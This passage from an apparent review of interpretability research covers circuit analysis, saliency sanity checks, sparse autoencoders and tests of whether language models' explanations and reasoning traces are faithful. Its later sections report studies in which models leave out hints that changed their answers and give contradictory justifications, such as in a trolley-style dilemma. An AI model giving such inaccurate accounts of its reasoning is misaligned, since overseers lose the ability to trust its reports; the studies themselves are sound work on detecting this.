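| Value from (0,0), which is 1 | 0 | 1 |

The unit is therefore irrelevant, slightly important or decisive depending on the comparison, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. A common score divides a patch's effect by the difference between the two inputs' normal outputs. It can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it is undefined when the outputs are equal, as they are for the patch that separated the variant from the "either" network. Barez and colleagues point to a newer score that stays between 0 and 1. The fixed range makes results easier to compare, but researchers still have to state and justify their choice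 of replacement.

### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Even when the interventions work as intended, they may not single out one account. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its units as logic gates that fitted the units' values.

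The team also started from the algorithms, testing two candidates against the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the hidden values with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each candidate. In a larger set of experiments, they widened the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of accounts found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer accounts, perhaps because less of their capacity was unused.

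The circuit counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. The team counted any circuit that reproduced the behaviour, even if some of its parts were unnecessary or the network still showed the behaviour without it. Adding an idle unit to one working circuit can therefore produce another.

The results for algorithms are harder to dismiss, and the variant shows how two algorithms can both pass. The "$x_2$ alone" algorithm matches the variant's hidden unit. The "neither" algorithm also gets all 16 swaps right if we match its variable to the hidden value and the direct copy of $x_1$ together. Those two numbers determine the output, so swapping both always produces the answer for the input they came from, as the "neither" algorithm predicts. This match is correct but uninformative, because it treats everything the output depends on as a single variable.

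Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest account did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, though it would help in a case like this. They suggest requiring an account to cover all of the network's states and to justify what it leaves out. Their networks were tiny, and they could not count the accounts of a language model, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

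### Matching any network to any algorithm

Which matches are allowed becomes critical when researchers go beyond rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the match can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The theorem requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are, and that no two inputs give the same hidden state. Every output must also be reachable from every layer, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

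The match between the algorithm and the network works like an enormous lookup table. Each hidden state belongs to only one input, so a complicated enough function can assign it whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. The function can also rearrange the hidden states so that every swap has the predicted effect. Any structure in the match may therefore come from the function rather than the network.

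Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such matches can be learned, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like those Wang and colleagues used. One example introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. A flexible matching function reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models. When the matching function was limited to rotations, interchange accuracy followed the model's progress during training much more closely.

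The flexible function had low accuracy on sentences containing names it had not been trained on. In a separate experiment with small networks, its accuracy never rose much above 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful function would succeed.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago. They argued that if computing only requires some mapping between physical states and the steps of a program, then almost anything computes almost everything. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm it can be matched to, but they deny that every match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new kinds of input. For example, an explanation found using prices in Canadian dollars should still work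 for prices in Turkish lira.

The failure on unfamiliar names supports this reply, because that match did not hold after even a small change to the task. Ordinary held-out examples are too weak a test, since the same function did well on new sentences with familiar names. Allowing only linear matches is a reasonable precaution for language models. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a large pretrained model has been shown to store a variable nonlinearly. However, small recurrent networks do store some information that way, and a linear search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a match's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that also arises in the dispute over complex probes.

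### Neurons, features and parameter components

Any account of a mechanism also depends on the units researchers use to describe it. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already part of the network, so researchers don't have to fit anything to find them. But a correct description of a circuit in terms of neurons may be impossible to understand, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things and many computations are spread over several neurons.

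A sparse autoencoder looks for more readable units by approximating each hidden state as

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i u_i \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction from a large dictionary and most of the activations $u_i$ are zero. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and name it after the inputs that activate it. Features are often easier to name than neurons, but they describe the network's states and leave out how its weights turn one state into the next. Barez and colleagues warn that an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured the computation, and that a sensible label doesn't show that the network uses the feature. The dictionary also depends on its size and training, and a larger one may split a feature into several narrower ones. If researchers already know which concept they want and have labelled examples, a simple probe often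 detects it better.

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which splits up the weights, approximates each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{U}_c \mathbf{V}_c^\top,$$

and a correction term supplies whatever the sum misses. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming hidden state and writes one direction in the result. Training favours pieces that are simple and minimises the number needed for any one input. It also searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and penalises that damage. Random removals could miss a case like the backup unit, where either of two parts can go but not both.

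In a four-layer language model, the team found pieces of attention computation that each spanned several heads. An account that treated each head as a unit would have split them up. The team also used these pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change its predictions about emotions. That is better evidence than a plausible label, because an edit based on a wrong account would probably have failed.

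Much is still unexplained. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers consists of many pieces. The team developed a way to group the pieces but rarely used it. They also acknowledge that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that large networks have such mechanisms.

### How much of a model the accounts cover

Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, but give no estimate of that fraction. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, but cite no study for that range. Even if the range is right, it applies only to a behaviour for which someone has already found a circuit, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and not to everything a large language model does.

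The computation required is one obstacle. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the strongest models are far larger. Researchers get cleaner circuits from models trained with more than 99% of their weights set to zero. Barez and colleagues report that circuits in these models were both necessary and sufficient in ablation tests. But the models perform worse than ordinary ones, take much more computation to train, and have been hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

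Low coverage matters most when researchers report that they found nothing. If they searched only the connections with the highest scores, a deceptive mechanism could be among the connections they didn't search. Barez and colleagues recommend stating this limit, for example by reporting that there was no deception circuit among the top 10% of components and connections by attribution score.

### One true explanation or several

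Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of its computations on its learned representations. In their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. This definition is consistent with the swap tests, in which the "neither" algorithm fitted the hidden unit of the "either" network but not the hidden unit of the variant.

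Several explanations of the same network can still all be true if they describe it at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation from the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that carries it out. The "either" network detects whether any input is on by checking whether both are off, and it performs that check with two weights of −1 and a bias of 1.

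The harder question is whether more than one explanation can be correct at the level of the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A useful explanation has to leave something out, and the network alone may not determine what to leave out. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Geiger and colleagues think the right explanation depends on what it is for.

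Two accounts of a network can simplify it differently because they serve different purposes, but if they predict different outputs for the same intervention, at least one must be wrong about that intervention. Researchers can carry it out to learn which. Other disputes end when someone finds a broader account. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory. A second team called that explanation incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are subsets of a group. A third team later found both incomplete and proposed a framework that covered the two.

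## Comparing with untrained networks and other training runs

Sutter and colleagues' flexible matching function fitted an algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights, which could not do the task. Researchers can test almost any explanation method on an untrained network in the same way. If the method explains the untrained network as well as the trained one, its explanations are poor evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers can also train the network again from a different random starting point and see whether the finding recurs.

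### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for saliency maps, the heat maps that display attributions for images. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recalculated the map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the training set right. Such a network has only memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

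The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Its maps did change with shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

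The edges in an image can appear in a gradient map even if the network's weights are random. Suppose a small convolutional network has one layer of ReLU units, each of which takes a 3-by-3 patch of pixels as input, and the network's output is the sum of their values. The gradient at a pixel then depends on which of the units whose patches include that pixel are active. In a uniform area, the units are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Around an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

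### When two maps count as similar

After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed the bird's shape. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the method's inventors, had already objected to an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In *A Note About*, they attributed the high correlations in that paper to two choices. The paper ignored signs, which treats a pixel that counts against a class like one that counts for it. It also included pixels that match the baseline, which always score zero. With a black baseline, these pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels,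 whichever networks produced them.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the remaining pixels, still ignoring signs, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It went no lower because Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's brightness, which is the same in both maps. Multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers already gives a correlation of 0.42. They claimed only that the experiment hadn't shown the method to be untrustworthy. Their reply is convincing about the scores, but less so about heat maps viewed without signs, because people will still see a bird in them after the output layer is randomized.

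The similarity measure can also reward a bad method. Adebayo and colleagues used one called the structural similarity index, which compares matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps:

$$\mathrm{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{c + 2\,m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k + v_A + v_B}.$$

Here $m$ is a patch's average, $v$ is its variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a map of pure noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so the index is very small, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, so the plain gradient's success may be partly due to its noise.

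Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so the grass should stay blank in the map. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry values past a layer. In one such network, the logits for 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with their original values after one layer was randomized. These objections apply mainly when only some of the layers are randomized.

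They also found that guided backpropagation predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did. This doesn't establish that the method is faithful, because most photographs in such datasets show one main object, and a map that just outlines that object could do well on this test if the network relies on it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task also affects this comparison. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and faithful maps of the two would then look alike. They therefore added shapes to some of the images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and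 both gave different maps for a random network. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it shows that guided backpropagation sometimes reflects what a network has learned.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs to the weight test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce noise. The other scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it doesn't have to compare two maps for similarity.

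### What passing shows

A method that passes the weight test depends on the weights, but it may still describe them incorrectly. In an extreme case, a method that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and reported the output as scores would pass easily, even though the scores would explain nothing about the network.

The small networks give a more realistic example. Changing the "both" network's weights to 2 and −1 and its bias to 0 changes its Integrated Gradients scores at (1,1) from 0.5 and 0.5 to 2 and −1. The method is sensitive to the weights, yet it gives the original "both" network and the "either" network identical scores. So low similarity after scrambling doesn't justify the inference in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) that the regions its method highlights "are indeed what the model sees".

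### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then described each sampled feature based on texts that activated it. They scored each description by how well that model could use it to judge whether the tokens marked in new texts were the ones that activated the feature.

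For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. High scores therefore seem to require a stable link between tokens and hidden states, which a random network preserves. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe accurately, even if the network has learned nothing.

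In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they had become more abstract. In the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness separately. They don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. The scores separated trained from random versions better in their smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

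In 2026 a follow-up kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The first fixed the direction that each feature adds to the hidden state, and the second fixed the weights that determine what activates it. The third let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The paper summarises the results like this:

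| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of hidden states explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version, for which Korznikov and colleagues report the close matches on the first two measures, is less random than it sounds. In a space with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, so the autoencoder can still learn a lot. The table is good evidence that the last stretch of training barely raises scores on these measures, but weaker evidence that an autoencoder can score well without learning meaningful directions.

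Their other experiment avoids this problem because the correct answer is known. They built each artificial hidden state by adding, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states fairly well using the wrong directions.

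### A null hypothesis for explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for chance matches, so some spots appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks need similar safeguards. An explanation method works from a limited sample of inputs and runs, so its output is a statistical estimate. Researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against a null hypothesis, such as that a network with random weights would give an equally good result.

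To run the test, they score the explanation of the trained network, then apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies and score each result. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the first score and $T_b$ is the score for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 20 copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19. If none do, it is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

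The paper applies this to probes, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, because random layers preserve much of the information about individual words, and a review that contains "awful" is probably negative. The comparison estimates what training added to the information already present in the input, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tasks estimate what the probe could have memorised.

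The choice of null hypothesis determines what a comparison tests. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of a small Pythia model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Because every copy started with the same learned embeddings, this difference shows what the trained layers add. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, or use a partly trained network as the comparison.

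*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one small network that each did the network's task perfectly, and a random network would be unlikely to match any of them. When several explanations fit like this, the paper recommends reporting all of them, since the test can't distinguish between them.

### Training the network again

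A finding that passes this test might still hold for only one set of weights. In He and colleagues' experiment, two training runs of one language model needed different numbers of attention heads to carry an answer. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar comparisons. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits across model sizes and across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The high-level mechanisms stayed the same, but the neurons that took part in them changed considerably. Rivière and Trott found that changing the random seed can change which layers contain the attention heads that matter most for telling a word's meanings apart.

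Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one training run. That is a good reason to leave the claim out of a general theory, but not a reason for an engineer to ignore it when monitoring or editing that particular model.

High-level mechanisms don't always recur either. Biderman and colleagues cite several cases where the mechanisms varied between runs, and the models' behaviour on unusual inputs varied with them. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra describes text classifiers that were trained with different seeds and fell into clusters that generalised differently. The final models alone could not rule out that one cluster was an earlier stage on the way to the other, so Saphra's team looked at several checkpoints. These ruled it out, because models near the centre of either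 cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some other models did move to the cluster that generalised better.

Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different features. The seeds are those of the autoencoders, not the network being explained, so the variation comes from the explanation method. Two autoencoders may both be useful descriptions of the same hidden states, but a feature that appears in only one of them is doubtful evidence that the network itself represents the corresponding concept as a unit.

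### Following a finding through training

Checkpoints also help researchers work out what a structure is for. Image classifiers often contain class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one output class. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that this selectivity harms performance. Ranadive and colleagues explained in 2023 why networks have these neurons anyway, by showing that they are left over from an early stage of training. Saphra compares such leftovers to the human tailbone. Someone who examined only the finished network could describe exactly what activates each selective neuron and still wrongly conclude that it is important for recognising its class.

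Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, have held up better. Researchers suspected that these heads help with in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that the heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improves. This timing supports the explanation, which would have been less plausible if the ability had appeared long before the heads.

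Biderman and colleagues cite two later results that complicate the link. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can appear early in training and later disappear. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that language models depend less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. So induction heads may explain how a model first manages a task but not how the finished model does it.

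Timing alone can't show that one change in a network caused another, since many things change at once during training. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to the drug instead of waiting for resistance to appear. In 2024, Chen and colleagues intervened on language models that suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improved. The researchers changed when the representation appeared during training, and Biderman and colleagues count the result as confirmation that the representation led to the improvement.

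## Testing a model's explanation of its own answers

A language model can generate explanations of its answers in ordinary words. A self-explanation is text the model writes to explain why it gave an answer, usually after the answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text the model writes before the answer.

Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a reasoning trace written before it can influence it, because a language model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer and whether the answer depends on the trace. A model may need every line of its trace to finish a calculation and still leave out that a hint from the user determined the result. It may also arrive at an answer while processing the question, then write a correct derivation that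 has no effect on that answer.

### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that needs no access to a model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a cue the second time, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer switches to B, the cue presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues found that such cues regularly changed models' answers but did not appear in the models' stated reasoning.

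Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models do.

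Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained a hint. The share of these runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and training method and model family predicted this share better than size did. When Young classified the same 10,276 runs with three classifiers, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's own opinion, agreement between two of the classifiers was barely better than chance.

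Young counted keywords and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that models acknowledged the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, and almost never only in the answer. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But a keyword match only shows that the text mentions the hint. A trace that says "the professor prefers B, but I should check" would count even if it never admits that the professor's view decided the answer. Final answers are also much shorter than traces, so they leave out most of what the traces contain. Whatever the reason, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

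A model that mentioned every hint it saw, whether or not it changed the answer, would get a perfect score on this test, because the test counts only the cases where the answer changed. The test also checks for only one known influence on the answer.

### Comparing stated with actual influence

A fairer score also counts edits that don't change the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If an edit adds the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, and its explanation should then mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

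Let $y$ and $y'$ be the answers before and after an insertion. The measure, called Phi-CCT, is a correlation over many insertions:

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \mathrm{Corr}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M}), \qquad \mathcal{I} = \mathbf{1}[y' \neq y], \quad \mathcal{M} = \mathbf{1}[\text{the explanation mentions the insertion}].$$

Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the model mentions 30 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.41. A model that mentions all 100, or none, gets no credit.

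Inserted adverbs and planted hints are rare in ordinary use, so in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of naturally occurring behaviour. Their system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and has a second model flag anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the results of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had evidently caused the error, so an explanation that didn't mention them would have missed the cause.

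Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to test methods that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 was shown a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Neither sparse autoencoder features nor two tools that describe activations in words improved its predictions. The tools' output usually covered both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated a causal link in 0.6% of cases. Claude could not run interventions, which would have nearly revealed the answer, so the result doesn't apply to methods such as activation patching.

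### Altering the trace

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by changing the trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. How closely the answers followed the altered text varied greatly between tasks.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to locate the steps that matter. They introduced an error into one step, for instance by changing $15 \times 2 = 30$ to $15 \times 2 = 32$, and deleted all the steps after it. They then measured the lead $D$ of the right answer's logit over its nearest rival, scaled so that models can be compared, and calculated the percentage lost:

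$$100 \times \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

They tested three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 examples per task. On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder lost about 96% of the lead and Gemma 2 lost 61%, so the answers depended heavily on the trace. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-Coder lost 84% and Llama lost 21%, but Gemma's lead grew by 52%. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, apparently without needing the trace.

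Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, after which further steps have little effect or a harmful one. Their figures don't support this as a general rule. They define the horizon as the step where an error does the most damage, so the effect must be smaller after it. That step fell between 70% and 85% in only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and for two models on the logic puzzles it was the last step. The design also makes a late decline more likely, as they acknowledge, because an error near the end leaves almost all of the correct work in place. Their experiment is better evidence that some answers don't depend on the trace than that the final steps generally have little effect.

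### Predicting the model's other answers

Another approach measures simulatability, which is how well an observer given an explanation can predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The "both" and "either" networks each output 1 at the input (1,1), so an observer who knows only that output cannot predict the output at (1,0). Given the explanation "both inputs had to be on", the observer can predict that the output at (1,0) will be 0.

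Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest such comparison, on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets were tables, whose entries they turned into short descriptions of, for example, a heart patient or a bank customer. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Each model chose between two answers, such as yes and no, and explained its choice, sometimes giving the explanation first. The researchers then chose a related case for comparison, making 7,000 pairs in total. For the tables, they used another entry from the same data that differed in at most two features, to avoid describing patients who couldn't exist.

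Five models acted as predictors, four of which were also among the 18 being explained. Each saw the original question, the answer and the related case, and guessed what the first model would say about the related case. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

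$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is $0.06/0.20 = 0.30$, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions less accurate.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
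| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors. Very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not do consistently better. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations were more useful to predictors than the reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

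The gain depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Going by the published accuracies, the two strongest predictors made 23% to 24% fewer errors with explanations, and the other three made 33% to 36% fewer. A better predictor can predict more correctly without explanations, so scores from studies with different predictors aren't comparable. People may also use explanations differently from models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with both people and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

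Mayne and colleagues argue that planted-cue tests will stop working as models improve. These tests are informative only when a cue changes the answer, and stronger models increasingly ignore cues. If a cue changes 2% of 1,000 answers, only 20 explanations are left to check. Tests that look for errors in reasoning will likewise have fewer errors to examine. But a model that uses a patient's age should always change some answers when the age changes, however capable it is, so tests based on ordinary differences will still produce explanations to check. Hints still changed more than a quarter of the answers in Young's experiment, so planted-cue tests still work on some models.

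### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything special about the model. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictors without explanations wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they made this error 12% to 20% of the time. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have produced some of this improvement.

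Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information that an outside observer lacks.

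The difference looks real but small. Across the five families, explanations by other models achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. The remainder could also have a simpler cause, because a model asked for its reasons might work out new ones from the question and the answer. The same weights will produce its answer to the next question, so these reasons should match its later behaviour better than another model's would, even if they contain no information about how it reached the first answer.

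In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to predict how edits to a prompt would affect behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

### Explanations that mislead

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

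The trolley case is a clear contradiction, but the percentages probably overstate how often explanations mislead. The definition requires all five predictors to be wrong with the explanation but doesn't require any of them to be right without it, so it may include cases that are just hard to predict. Random variation in the models' answers also plays a limited part. For Qwen 3 32B, perfectly predicting its most common answers would have produced a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

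Gains also varied widely between subjects. The gain was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the gains for the two models tested were 3% and 9%. Explanations helped least on the questions where people might most want to know why a model answered as it did. When models predicted income, changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation, so the small gains don't mean that the explanations were concealing prejudice. In at least one case, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when a person's race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither.

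### Reports that change with the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested models' reports of their own condition, such as "I'm frustrated", rather than their reasons for an answer. A report is semantically invariant if it stays the same when only the wording around it changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they rated their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In one condition, they could also use a tool described as clearing processing strain and restoring a neutral state. In another, the extra tool only checked the system's status. Neither tool affected the task.

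| Model | Change in rating after the "relief" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
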